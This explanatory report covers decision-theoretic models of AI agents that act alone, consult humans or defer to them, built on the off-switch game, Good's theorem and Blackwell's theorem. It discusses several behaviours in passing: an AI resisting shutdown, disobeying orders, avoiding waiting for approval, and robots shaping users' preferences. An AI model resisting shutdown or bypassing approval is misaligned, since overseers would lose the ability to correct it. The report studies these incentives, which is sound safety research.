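# When an AI agent that consults humans performs as well as a fully autonomous one

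## Acting alone, asking a human, and leaving the decision to a human

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as booking travel, editing files or driving a car. Some agents act entirely by themselves, while others first ask a person for information or permission. Asking slows the work down and takes up the person's time, so designers have reason to wonder what the person contributes, and when an agent that consults people does as well as one that never does. Researchers in decision theory and AI safety have worked out formal answers. The central one is that the two agents do equally well if the human can't tell the agent anything about the situation that it doesn't already know.

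Much of this work grew out of a safety problem. A machine with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human stop it. To work out when the robot has an incentive to wait for the human, the paper compares how well things turn out for her when the robot acts without asking and when it leaves the decision to her.

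### The parts of a decision

The models use the same few terms. The *state* is everything about the world that affects how good an outcome will be, whether or not anyone knows it. For a hotel booking, the state includes both the street noise and the guest's tastes, since a room that delights one traveller will annoy another. An *observation* is what one party has learned about the state. The human and the agent each have their own observation, and the two may overlap. An *action* is one of the available options, such as booking the hotel or not.

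*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, treats an action as a function that assigns a utility to every state, so that f(ω) is the utility of taking action f when the true state is ω. Usually nobody knows the true state, and so one takes an average in which each state counts in proportion to its probability:

expected utility of f = sum over all states ω of p(ω) × f(ω)

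An action that brings 60 with probability one half and −40 otherwise has an expected utility of 10.

It matters that the state covers both facts and tastes, because an agent that knows exactly what a person wants may still need to consult her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that the human may know a fact that the robot doesn't, and that without it the robot could choose something she knows to be disastrous. In their own model, the robot is unsure only about how much the human would value the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the model so that the human and the agent each see only part of the state, which means either can be uncertain about both facts and tastes.

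This section makes two assumptions. The first is *common payoff*, which means that the human's utility function scores both the human and the agent. The agent has no aims of its own, so if it disagrees with the human about what to do, either one of them knows something the other doesn't or one of them has made a mistake. This is a big assumption about a real machine, and a system with some other goal would need a different analysis. The second assumption is that asking the human doesn't lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues build this in by giving an action the same payoff whether the agent takes it directly or waits and gets approval first.

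### A hotel booking

The standard example comes from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on how to keep control of advanced AI. Robbie, a robot assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Harriet but doesn't know how much she would like it at that price. As far as Robbie can tell, the net value of the booking to Harriet is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60.

Suppose first that Robbie must decide alone. Booking has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range, and dropping the plan has a utility of 0. So Robbie books, even though there is a 40 percent chance that this will make Harriet unhappy.

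Now let Robbie explain the plan and wait for an answer. Harriet knows her own mind, so she approves if the booking is worth more than zero to her and otherwise says no. Robbie expects a refusal with probability 0.4, which leads to a utility of 0. With probability 0.6 she approves, and in that case the value lies somewhere between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. The expected utility of proposing the booking is therefore

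0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

which is 8 more than the expected utility of booking unasked. The difference comes entirely from the bookings that Harriet would have hated. They make up 40 percent of the possibilities and cost her 20 on average, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Russell also mentions the reverse case, where the range is −60 to +40 and the average is −10. Acting alone, Robbie would drop the plan and get 0. If it proposed the booking instead, Harriet would approve with probability 0.4 and gain 20 on average when she did, so proposing is worth 8. The gain is the same as before, but here it comes from making a good booking that Robbie would have passed up.

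### Four kinds of agent and a ceiling

From here on, *performance* means the human's expected utility under a given arrangement, written as V with a label for the arrangement.

A *fully autonomous agent* acts on its own observation and never asks a human. Its performance, V-alone, is the highest expected utility it can get from any action given its observation, averaged over all the observations it might make. Robbie is a fully autonomous agent when booking without asking, and has a V-alone of 10.

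A *consulting agent* hears the human's input and then makes the decision itself. V-consult is calculated the same way, except that the agent now chooses based on both its own observation and the human's input. The highest possible V-consult depends on how much information the input contains. For example, a guest might describe her tastes at length or just nod.

A *deferring agent* always leaves the final decision to the human, and its performance is V-defer. The robot that announces its plan and waits is a deferring agent. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models another, a "blindly obedient" robot that carries out whatever order it gets.

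A *selectively deferring agent* decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to the human. V-select is its performance when it divides the cases in the best possible way. Milli and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should defer selectively. It should yield when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on the manual mode by accident.

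None of the four can perform better than V-pooled, the performance of the best decision anyone could make using everything the human and the agent know between them. There may be no practical way to reach it, because the human may be unable to put what she knows into words, and the agent may have seen more than it can pass on.

### Other uses of the word "autonomous"

Researchers disagree about what an autonomous agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and most of the scales it collects treat less human involvement as more autonomy. One, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has four levels. At the first, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it proposes an action and goes ahead if a human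 approves, as Robbie does with the hotel. At the third, it acts unless someone steps in, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. Only the fourth level is "fully autonomous" in the sense used here. Another scale in the survey, by Feng and colleagues, has a level at which the user needs to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't get past, which is a form of selective deferral.

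According to Lassiter and Bent, Feng and colleagues also argue that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. This fits the four agents here, since the same machine could run under any of the arrangements, which differ in who decides and on what information.

A second group of authors calls a machine autonomous if it listens to people but is free to disobey them. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) uses the word in this sense. One of its examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when going would be unsafe. The dog hears the order and disobeys, so it is a consulting agent in the terms of the previous section. The paper also proposes letting the user override the machine's objection, which would make the dog a deferring agent whenever its owner insisted.

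Milli and colleagues also use the word in this second sense. They define the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward a robot earns by choosing for itself after hearing an order instead of simply carrying it out. In this report's terms, that is V-consult minus V-defer, with the order as the human's input. They prove that the advantage is never negative for an ideal robot, and that it is positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. The robot in the model learns what the human wants only from her orders, so the proof does not show that robots do better without human input. Someone who read "autonomous" as "never asks" would mistakenly think it did.

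### Which arrangement can do better than which

Some comparisons hold whatever the details of the case, as long as asking is free and both parties make the best use of what they know:

V-alone ≤ V-consult ≤ V-pooled

V-alone ≤ V-select ≤ V-pooled

V-defer ≤ V-select

A consulting agent can always ignore what the human says and do what it would have done alone, so it need not do worse than V-alone. It can't do better than V-pooled, because the human can't tell it more than she knows. A selectively deferring agent could hand over no cases, which gives V-alone, or every case, which gives V-defer, so the best way of dividing the cases must be at least as good as either. It also can't do better than V-pooled, because whoever decides a case has no more than the pooled information.

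Either V-consult or V-select can be higher. If the human's input conveys everything she knows, V-consult equals V-pooled, and nothing can exceed it. If the input conveys very little, V-consult may barely improve on V-alone, and handing some of the decisions to the human could work better.

V-defer and V-alone have no fixed order either. In Russell's example, V-defer is higher, at 18 against 10. V-alone can be higher when the human has poor judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in front of the child.

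But V-defer can fall below V-alone even if the human reasons perfectly. Suppose we change the hotel example so that there is an even chance that builders are working next door. If they are, the booking is worth −20 to Harriet, however much she would otherwise like the hotel. If not, its value lies between −40 and +60, as before. Robbie has checked whether the builders are there, but Harriet knows only the odds.

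If Robbie decides alone, it drops the plan when there are builders and makes the booking when there are none. That gives 0 half of the time and 10 the other half, so V-alone is 5.

If Robbie always proposes the booking and passes on nothing else, Harriet has to allow for the builders herself. If a quiet stay is worth t, the booking is worth 0.5 × t + 0.5 × (−20) to her, which is positive only if t is above 20. This happens 40 percent of the time, and t averages 40 in those cases, so the bookings she approves are worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 on average. V-defer is therefore 0.4 × 10 = 4. Although Harriet has made no mistake, she would have been slightly better off with a robot that never asked.

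If Robbie defers selectively, it cancels the plan when there are builders and proposes it when there are none. Harriet knows this, so she can infer from any proposal that the hotel is quiet, and she approves whenever t is positive. The result is 18 half of the time and 0 the other half, so V-select is 9. If Robbie consults instead, it gets the same 9 by asking Harriet whether she would like the hotel when quiet and booking only if she says yes and there are no builders.

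| | Russell's example | With possible builders |
|---|---|---|
| V-alone | 10 | 5 |
| V-defer | 18 | 4 |
| V-select | 18 | 9 |
| V-consult | 18 | 9 |
| V-pooled | 18 | 9 |

V-select reaches the ceiling in both columns, but it won't always do so, because whoever ends up with a case decides it knowing only what they have seen and what the handover reveals. Here the handover reveals everything Robbie knows.

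### Two meanings of "match"

Saying that a consulting agent performs as well as an autonomous one can mean that involving the human doesn't reduce performance, or that leaving the human out doesn't reduce it. In Russell's example, the first claim is true and the second is false, because involving Harriet brings a gain of 8, which a robot that never asks her gives up.

Involving the human does not reduce performance if V-consult, or V-defer, is at least as high as V-alone. This always holds for an ideal consulting agent when asking carries no penalty. It can fail for a deferring agent, as in the examples of the toddler and of Harriet, who is perfectly sensible but has builders next door. Leaving the human out does not reduce performance if V-alone is as high as V-consult or, in the strictest sense, as high as V-pooled. Neither condition follows from the definitions. But Russell points out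 that if Robbie were already certain of Harriet's preferences, and so could predict her answer, it would gain nothing by asking.

Garber and colleagues found a sufficient condition for each claim. The human can make all the decisions without loss if she decides rationally and knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Likewise, the agent can make them all without loss if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Neither condition requires knowing the full state.

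A tie between a human who decides alone and an agent that decides alone is weak evidence that they are interchangeable and that one of them could go, because they might do better together. In the example with the builders, suppose that a noisy stay were worth about −15.3 to Harriet instead of −20. V-defer would then rise to 5, level with V-alone, but the human and the robot could still reach 9 together.

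## Why free advice cannot make an ideal agent worse off

In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before a decision. A human's answer is one kind of observation, so the theorem applies to an agent that asks for advice. It formalises the idea that the agent can always ignore the answer.

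Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who imagined someone considering a bet on a horse named Eclipse. One estimate of the horse's chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another uses many further facts. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, and it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well with the second estimate as with the first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) shows that others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey, in a two-page note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 article.

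### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the agent has made its own observation and can either choose an action now or ask a question first. The question has a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which will come back, and p(E) is the probability that it will be E. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of action f now, and EU(f | E) for its expected utility once the agent has learned E. Good's theorem is then

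sum over all answers E of p(E) × (highest EU(f | E) of any action f) ≥ highest EU(f) of any action f

The left side is the value of asking first and the right side is the value of deciding now.

To prove this, let g be the best action now. The agent can still choose g after any answer E, so its best option at that point is worth at least EU(g | E). Multiplying by p(E) and adding up over the answers shows that the left side is at least the sum of p(E) × EU(g | E). That sum equals EU(g), the right side, because averaging over all the answers gives the expected utility g had before the question.

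Neth illustrates the theorem in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses, A and B, which seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse gains 1 if it wins and loses 2 if it doesn't. Rain and sunshine are also equally likely. A has a three-quarters chance of winning in the rain, and B has the same chance in sunshine. The table shows each bet's expected payoff in each kind of weather, multiplied by the probability of that weather.

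| | Rain | Sunshine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1/8 | −5/8 | −1/2 |
| Bet on B | −5/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who decides now has to pick a single row, and the best row totals 0. If they hear an accurate weather forecast first, they can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The two calculations differ only in whether one adds before or after picking the best, and picking the best entry in each column can never give a lower total. Skyrms presents Good's proof in this form in *The Value of Knowledge*.

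The theorem is about the agent's own expectations, so a free answer can still turn out badly. For example, rain may lead the bettor to back A, and A may lose. Neth mentions in a footnote that the argument does not work for someone deciding whether another person should get more information, as Good pointed out in 1974. A person who decides whether to let an AI agent ask questions is in that position. She will agree that V-consult is at least V-alone if she shares the agent's probabilities and trusts it to use the answers well, but she may reasonably prefer that it not ask if she thinks it will read too much into them.

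### When an answer has no decision value

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the *decision value* of the question, meaning how much the answer raises expected utility in this particular decision. It equals

sum over all answers E of p(E) × (highest EU(f | E) − EU(g | E))

None of these terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means that g is a best action after every answer. Conversely, if an action is best after every answer, it is also best now, and the two sides are equal. Advice therefore has zero decision value exactly when one action is best whatever the answer is. This holds even if some answers make a second action equally good, because the agent gains nothing by switching to it.

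An agent that is already certain of the answer, like Robbie when it can predict Harriet's reply, meets this condition automatically.

But an answer can also tell the agent a great deal and still have no decision value. Suppose the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from 10 to 90 to Harriet. If the only alternative is to drop the plan, Robbie will book no matter what exact figure she gives. Now suppose there is also a second hotel that is certain to be worth 30 to her. Without asking, Robbie books the first hotel and expects 50. If it asks, it has a one in four chance of learning that the first hotel is worth less than 30, and it then gains 10 on average by switching. Asking is now worth 2.5, although Harriet's answer contains the same information as before. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell deals with input that has no value in any decision.

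The tie breaks in favor of asking a free question whenever some possible answer would make the agent's current choice worse than an alternative. In another variant of the hotel example, Neth lets the booking be worth anything from −10 to 90, and the robot is 90 percent sure the human will want it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

### What counts as free

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion that informed decisions are always at least as good as uninformed ones "clearly false". People often do better without more information, and the theorem holds only because its premises exclude those cases.

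The observation has to be free, meaning that it changes only the agent's beliefs. An observation that takes time or effort is not free. As Neth remarks, nobody thinks you must read every review before you buy a vacuum cleaner. If asking lowers the payoff by a fixed amount, it is worthwhile only when the decision value exceeds that amount.

Asking must also not remove any of the agent's options. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, and Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The proof fails here because the test used up the match, so g, the best action before the test, is no longer available.

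A deferring agent has to obey the answer, so it also loses an option, and the theorem does not automatically cover it. Neth bases a separate objection about misleading signals on this gap.

Finally, the human's preferences must stay the same. Neth points out that a robot's proposal might change what the human wants. If Harriet comes to like expensive hotels because Robbie keeps suggesting them, the two sides of the inequality use different utilities for the same booking, and comparing them no longer means much. Neth adds that a robot scored on how well it satisfies people might have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

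### Agents with a different decision rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on Good's theorem to argue that a robot would let people switch it off. They called the robot's reason for waiting "exactly analogous" to the result that information has non-negative value. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth objects that an AI agent may not satisfy the theorem's premises. A robot that has reason to avoid learning what a person wants may also have reason not to wait for her.

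His first example is philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. With two possible outcomes, expected utility is the utility of the worse one plus the difference in utility between them times the probability of the better one. Buchak's rule replaces that probability with a function of it. For a cautious person, the function might be the square, so a 90 percent chance counts as 0.81. With more outcomes, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the squared probability of getting that better outcome or one at least as good.

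Suppose Robbie follows this rule, and the hotel is worth 100 to Harriet with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. Booking at once scores −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62. Robbie could first ask Harriet's brother, who knows her tastes but sometimes gets them wrong. In 100 cases like this one, the brother would advise against 20 bookings, of which Harriet would have hated 8 and liked 12. He would approve the other 80, and she would like 78 of them.

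After a "no", the chance that Harriet would like the hotel is only 0.6, so booking scores −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28 and Robbie drops the plan. After a "yes", it books. Asking therefore leads to −100 with probability 0.02, to 0 with probability 0.2 and to 100 with probability 0.78. The score is

−100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.78² × 100 ≈ 57

which is less than 62, and so Robbie would rather not hear the brother's opinion. An agent that maximised expected utility would book even after a "no", because the booking would still be worth 20 on average, and it would lose nothing by listening. Neth explains the difference by saying that risk-weighted agents give special weight to the danger of misleading evidence, such as a mistaken "no".

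Neth's other example is an agent with imprecise credences, which uses a range of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for an exact one. Suppose the agent judges bets by the lowest expected utility in its range, and is offered a bet that wins 60 if a fair coin has landed heads and loses 40 otherwise. The bet's expected utility is 10, so the agent would accept it. Now suppose the agent's probability for some unrelated claim ranges from 0 to 1, and someone offers to reveal whether that claim and "the coin landed heads" are both true or both false, or whether only one is true. After either answer, heads is exactly as probable as the claim or as its negation, so the probability of heads also ranges from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utility is now a loss of 40, and the agent turns down the bet. If it can foresee this, it will prefer not to be told.

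The theorem can also fail for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is to take only the opaque box. If the predictor let you look inside first, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the million isn't there, so a follower of this theory would refuse to look.

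These examples would matter little if designers could build agents that maximise expected utility. A referee put this objection to Neth, suggesting that if the alternatives to such agents are risky, we should accept agents that are insensitive to risk and ambiguity. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are sensitive to both and may want agents that share their attitudes, so being unable to share them is a significant drawback.

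The size of that loss depends on what kind of caution people want. Expected utility already allows for some caution, since a person who values each extra dollar less than the last will turn down some fair bets. Only caution beyond this needs a rule like Buchak's. But if Harriet judges gambles by such a rule, expected utility is also the wrong measure of how well Robbie serves her, and a robot that refuses to ask her brother may be doing what she would want.

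### Answers that overlap

Good assumes that the possible answers form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one is true and the agent learns which. Neth mentions this assumption among the theorem's known limits, and a small change to the hotel example shows what can go wrong without it.

Harriet wants a small, a medium or a large room, each with probability one third, and only a medium room is available. Booking it is worth 15 to her if she wants a medium room and −10 otherwise, so the expected utility is about −1.7 and Robbie would drop the plan. Now suppose Harriet answers truthfully but sometimes vaguely. If she wants a medium room she says so, if she wants a small one she says "not a large one", and if she wants a large one she says "not a small one".

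Suppose Robbie takes these words at face value. After "not a large one", it thinks small and medium are equally likely, and the booking seems worth 2.5. The same happens after "not a small one". Robbie therefore books the room whatever Harriet says, and does worse than if it had never asked.

The three facts that Robbie learns overlap, because each is compatible with a medium room. Robbie should have noticed that Harriet would have said "medium" if she had wanted a medium room. The three things she might *say* form a partition, so free advice again cannot make an agent worse off if it reasons from the fact that she said them.

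An unclear answer, by contrast, does no harm in itself. If Harriet mumbles, Robbie may end up only 80 percent sure that she said yes. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extended Good's result to this kind of uncertain evidence, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising probabilities. Skyrms then dropped almost every assumption about how the new beliefs come about, keeping only the condition that the agent trusts its future beliefs. This means that if the agent supposes it will later give a claim a probability of 0.8, it must give the claim a probability of 0.8 under that supposition now.

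### Agents that doubt their own reasoning

An agent may have good reason to withhold that trust. Good assumed that the agent will update by *conditionalisation*, so that its new probability for a claim A after learning E is p(A and E) / p(E). Skyrms observes that the proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update this way and that it will then choose the best action.

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain they will update by conditionalisation. People make well-known mistakes with probabilities, and any physical system can break down. Neth's paper on off-switching adds that exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Real AI agents will have to approximate it.

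Neth illustrates the effect of such doubt with Ann, who can bet on the second of two coin flips. She thinks the coin may be biased but has no idea which way. A small bet on either side wins or loses 1, and a large bet wins 2 or loses 10. Before the first flip, she considers heads and tails equally likely, so the small bets have an expected value of 0 and the large bets −4. The best she can expect is therefore 0.

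Ann can watch the first flip for free. If it lands heads, the probability that the second also lands heads should rise to two thirds. A small bet on heads is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, while a large one is worth 4/3 − 10/3 = −2. If Ann were sure to reason correctly, she would watch the flip and gain 1/3.

But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will overreact and become, say, 95 percent sure of a second heads. The large bet would then look better to her than the small one, and she would take it. (Neth uses 90 percent, at which the two bets come out exactly equal, so the figure has to be slightly higher.) By her present reckoning, watching the flip is worth

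(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7. In that case Ann does better to look away. She hasn't made any mistake, and she may never make one. She is maximising expected utility, and she refuses free and relevant information because she isn't sure what she will do with it. Teachers who hide the names on essays before marking them have a similar reason, since they might give a student's earlier grades too much weight.

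Neth also proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to not conditionalising, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free information. Suppose the correct probability of a claim after some answer is r, but the agent might end up with a higher probability q. The stakes of a bet on the claim can then be set so that the bet is bad at r but looks good at q, so the agent would be better off without the answer. The proof assumes that outcomes of every intermediate value are available, and that the agent's errors are unrelated to which action is best.

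This result weakens a common argument for expected utility theory. Several critics of rival theories object that following them sometimes means avoiding free information. Neth replies that the same is true of expected utility theory once people allow for their own mistakes. Designers therefore can't restore Good's guarantee just by choosing the right decision rule.

This matters more in practice when the errors are more likely and more is at stake. The proof shows only that some harmful choice exists. In Ann's case, watching the flip is still worthwhile if she puts her chance of overreacting below one in seven. An agent that reasons well will usually expect to gain from free advice. Neth answers that "usually" is too weak for a safety guarantee, since a powerful agent that fails to defer even once might do something irreversible.

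## When human input adds nothing to what the agent knows

An answer that doesn't help with one decision can help with another, as Harriet's exact figure did once Robbie had a second hotel to consider. Someone who wants to build an agent that never asks therefore needs a stronger condition, one that makes human input useless for every decision. Input meets this condition if it is *redundant*, meaning that it doesn't change the probability of any state once the agent has taken its own observation into account.

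### A doctor's second opinion

Suppose an agent reads scans to decide whether patients have a certain disease, and half of them do. A correct diagnosis has a utility of 1 and an incorrect one has a utility of 0, so performance is the share of patients the agent diagnoses correctly. Half of the scans are easy, and the agent gets 95 percent of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets only 60 percent of those right. It knows which scans are hard, and it is no more likely to miss the disease than to raise a false alarm. V-alone is

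0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

A doctor examines the same patients in person, without looking at the scans. She diagnoses 70 percent correctly in each half, and within each half her mistakes are independent of the agent's. V-defer is therefore 70 percent. She is less accurate than the agent, but the agent can still gain by asking her.

On an easy scan, the agent should keep its own diagnosis even if the human disagrees. The agent's odds of being right start at 19 to 1. The human is right 7/3 times as often as she is wrong, so her disagreement divides those odds by 7/3, leaving about 8 to 1. On a hard scan, the agent's odds start at only 3 to 2 and her disagreement lowers them to 9 to 14, so the agent should adopt her diagnosis.

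The two of them disagree about 46 of every 100 hard scans. She is right about 28 of these and the agent about 18, so the agent gains 10 correct diagnoses by following her. V-consult is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825

### A doctor who copies the agent

Now suppose the agent asks a different doctor, who doesn't examine anyone. He reads the agent's diagnosis in the patient's file and repeats it, except that in 10 percent of cases he slips and writes the opposite. He is as likely to slip with a sick patient as with a healthy one. He is right when he copies a correct diagnosis or reverses a wrong one, so V-defer is

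0.9 × 0.775 + 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.72

The copying doctor is slightly more accurate than the doctor who examined the patients, but the agent can learn nothing from him. Suppose a hard scan leaves the agent 60 percent sure that a patient is sick, and the copying doctor writes "healthy". He had a 10 percent chance of writing that whether the patient is sick or well, so the agent should remain 60 percent sure, and V-consult stays at 77.5 percent.

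Garber and colleagues define redundancy as conditional independence. The human's observation is redundant if

p(human's observation | state, agent's observation) = p(human's observation | agent's observation)

This means that if you already knew what the agent had seen, learning the true state would not help you predict what the human had seen. By Bayes' rule, the condition also implies that

p(state | both observations) = p(state | agent's observation)

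so the human's observation cannot change the agent's mind about anything that matters to the outcome. A doctor who also knows the football results can still be redundant.

Redundant input can also be described as a *garbling*, a noisy copy of a signal made without looking at the state again. A random device could imitate the human's redundant input perfectly using only the agent's observation. For the copying doctor, the device would repeat the agent's diagnosis with probability 0.9 and reverse it otherwise.

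Whether human input is redundant depends on what the agent already knows. In an example from Garber and colleagues that amounts to two coin tosses, the human sees one coin and the agent sees the other. An action gains 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help, because the action is worth 0.5 on average whichever side that coin shows. But someone who saw both would act only when they differed, which raises the expected payoff to 1, so the human's coin is not redundant.

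The same example shows why the definition of a garbling needs care when there are two parties. If the human and the agent can't talk, their best payoff is 0.75. Now suppose a go-between looks at both coins, tells the human only whether they differ, and shows the agent nothing. That message contains less information than the two coins, so it counts as a noisy version of the pair, but the best payoff rises to 1 because the human learns something about the agent's coin. Noise can't raise the best payoff if it is added to each party's observation separately.

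Redundant input is harmless only if the agent recognises it as redundant. If the agent knew that the copying doctor is right 72 percent of the time but assumed that he examines the patients himself, it would trust him over its own reading of the hard scans. He is right on only 58 percent of those, so its performance would fall to 76.5 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in people who take advice from an AI. A doctor who doesn't realise that the AI has already used a test result may count it twice.

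### Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians use the word *experiment* for any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the state. A scan and a doctor's opinion are both experiments in this sense. Experiment P is at least as informative as experiment Q if everyone can do at least as well with P as with Q, whatever their options, utilities and prior beliefs. David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when Q is a garbling of P, meaning that one could reproduce the probabilities of Q's signals in every state by adding noise to P. His result makes it possible to compare experiments without checking infinitely many decisions.

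Blackwell set out his method in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Sherman and Stein then proved that it agrees with an earlier way of comparing experiments when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a streamlined proof of the result, which is also known as the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem.

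If Q is a garbling of P, anyone who has P can add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with Q, so they can't be worse off with P. More surprisingly, if Q is not a garbling of P, Q is better for some decision.

We can apply the theorem to advice by comparing the agent's observation alone with its observation combined with the human's input. If the input is redundant, the agent could simulate it, so receiving it from the human doesn't help in any decision. Otherwise, there is some decision in which the input helps.

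One can construct such a decision from a bet. Suppose a hard scan leaves the agent 60 percent sure that a patient is sick, and the probability rises to about 78 percent if the doctor who examined the patient agrees. The agent can take a bet that costs 70 and pays 100 if the patient is sick. It would decline without her opinion, because it would expect to lose 10, but it accepts if she agrees, because it then expects to gain about 8. The same method works for any input that isn't redundant. Some answer must raise the probability of some state, so one can set the price of a bet on that state between its expected payout before the answer and its expected payout after. The method fails with the copying doctor, whose answers leave the probability at 60 percent.

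In forecasting, every change of probability matters. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading forecasts that gives people a reason to state their real probabilities, and Pruss (2025) shows that Blackwell's comparison can also be expressed in terms of such rules. Amin and colleagues note that with a logarithmic rule, the value of a signal equals its *mutual information* with the state, a standard measure of how much the signal reveals about the state. The extra value of the human's input is therefore the mutual information between the input and the state once the agent's observation is known, which is zero only if the input is redundant.

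### Informative answers that never change the decision

The theorem guarantees only that non-redundant input helps in some decision, which the agent may never face. Suppose a better agent gets 90 percent of all scans right, easy or hard, and again asks the doctor who examines patients. If she agrees with the agent, its probability of being right rises to about 95 percent. If she disagrees, it falls to about 79 percent. Her answer is informative, worth about 0.04 bits under the logarithmic rule, but the agent's own diagnosis remains more likely whatever she says, so V-consult equals V-alone as long as both kinds of error are equally bad.

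| | V-alone | V-defer | V-consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, doctor who examines patients | 77.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Original agent, doctor who copies | 77.5% | 72% | 77.5% |
| Better agent, doctor who examines patients | 90% | 70% | 90% |

Asking and not asking tie in both of the last two rows, but only the tie with the copying doctor would remain if the penalties changed. Suppose the penalty is 6 for failing to treat a sick patient and 1 for treating a healthy one. Out of 100 patients, the better agent would send home the 50 it considers healthy, including 5 who are sick, and treat the other 50, including 5 who are healthy. The total penalty is 5 × 6 + 5 × 1 = 35.

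If the agent asks the doctor about the 50 patients it was going to send home, she will say, on average, that 17 of them are sick. About 3.5 of those 17 actually are, and the other 13.5 are not. Treating all 17 costs 13.5 but avoids a cost of 21, which lowers the total to 27.5. The total falls because the doctor's answer now changes what the agent does, even though she knows no more than before.

For an agent with a single fixed task, it is enough that the human's answers never change the decision. An agent that does many kinds of work, or whose users may disagree about how serious different mistakes are, needs the stronger condition that the answers add nothing to what it knows.

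### Who can decide alone

Garber and colleagues use redundancy to state their condition for letting one party make all the decisions in the off-switch game. A *policy* is a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and a pair of policies, one for each party, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff. Their Proposition 4.3 has two parts:

- If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent never waits for her approval.
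- If the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always waits for her approval.

The proof begins with the special case of an agent that knows exactly what the human has seen. It takes any optimal pair of policies, in which the agent may sometimes wait for the human's decision. Since the agent knows the human's observation and her policy, it can work out whether she would approve. Instead of waiting, it can take the action if she would approve and shut itself off if she wouldn't. This new policy never waits and always produces the same outcome as the original, so it is also optimal.

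The agent can also act optimally without ever waiting when the human has only a noisy copy of what it has seen. If she saw exactly what the agent sees, some optimal pair of policies would never make the agent wait, by the argument above. Garber and colleagues use a version of Blackwell's theorem for several players, due to Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, to show that adding noise to her observation cannot raise the best possible payoff. The agent that never waits doesn't rely on her observation, so its payoff stays the same and its policy is still optimal.

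The proof of the second part swaps the roles of the human and the agent. If the human knows exactly what the agent has seen, the agent can always wait and let her approve the action whenever it is worth taking. The same strategy works if the agent's observation is only a noisy copy of hers, because an agent that always waits doesn't use what it sees. The original off-switch game is an example, because the human knows everything the robot has observed.

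The agent that works with the copying doctor gets 40 percent of the hard scans wrong, so it is far from knowing the whole state, but it still has no reason to ask him. An agent that is unsure has a reason to ask only if the other person might have evidence that it lacks.

Under the proposition, the agent doesn't need to wait, but waiting isn't necessarily harmful. If the copying doctor realised he had nothing to add, he could approve everything the agent proposed, and the agent would lose nothing by waiting for him. V-defer is only 72 percent because the doctor relies on his own faulty notes. The proposition covers a single decision in which approval carries no penalty and the human is rational.

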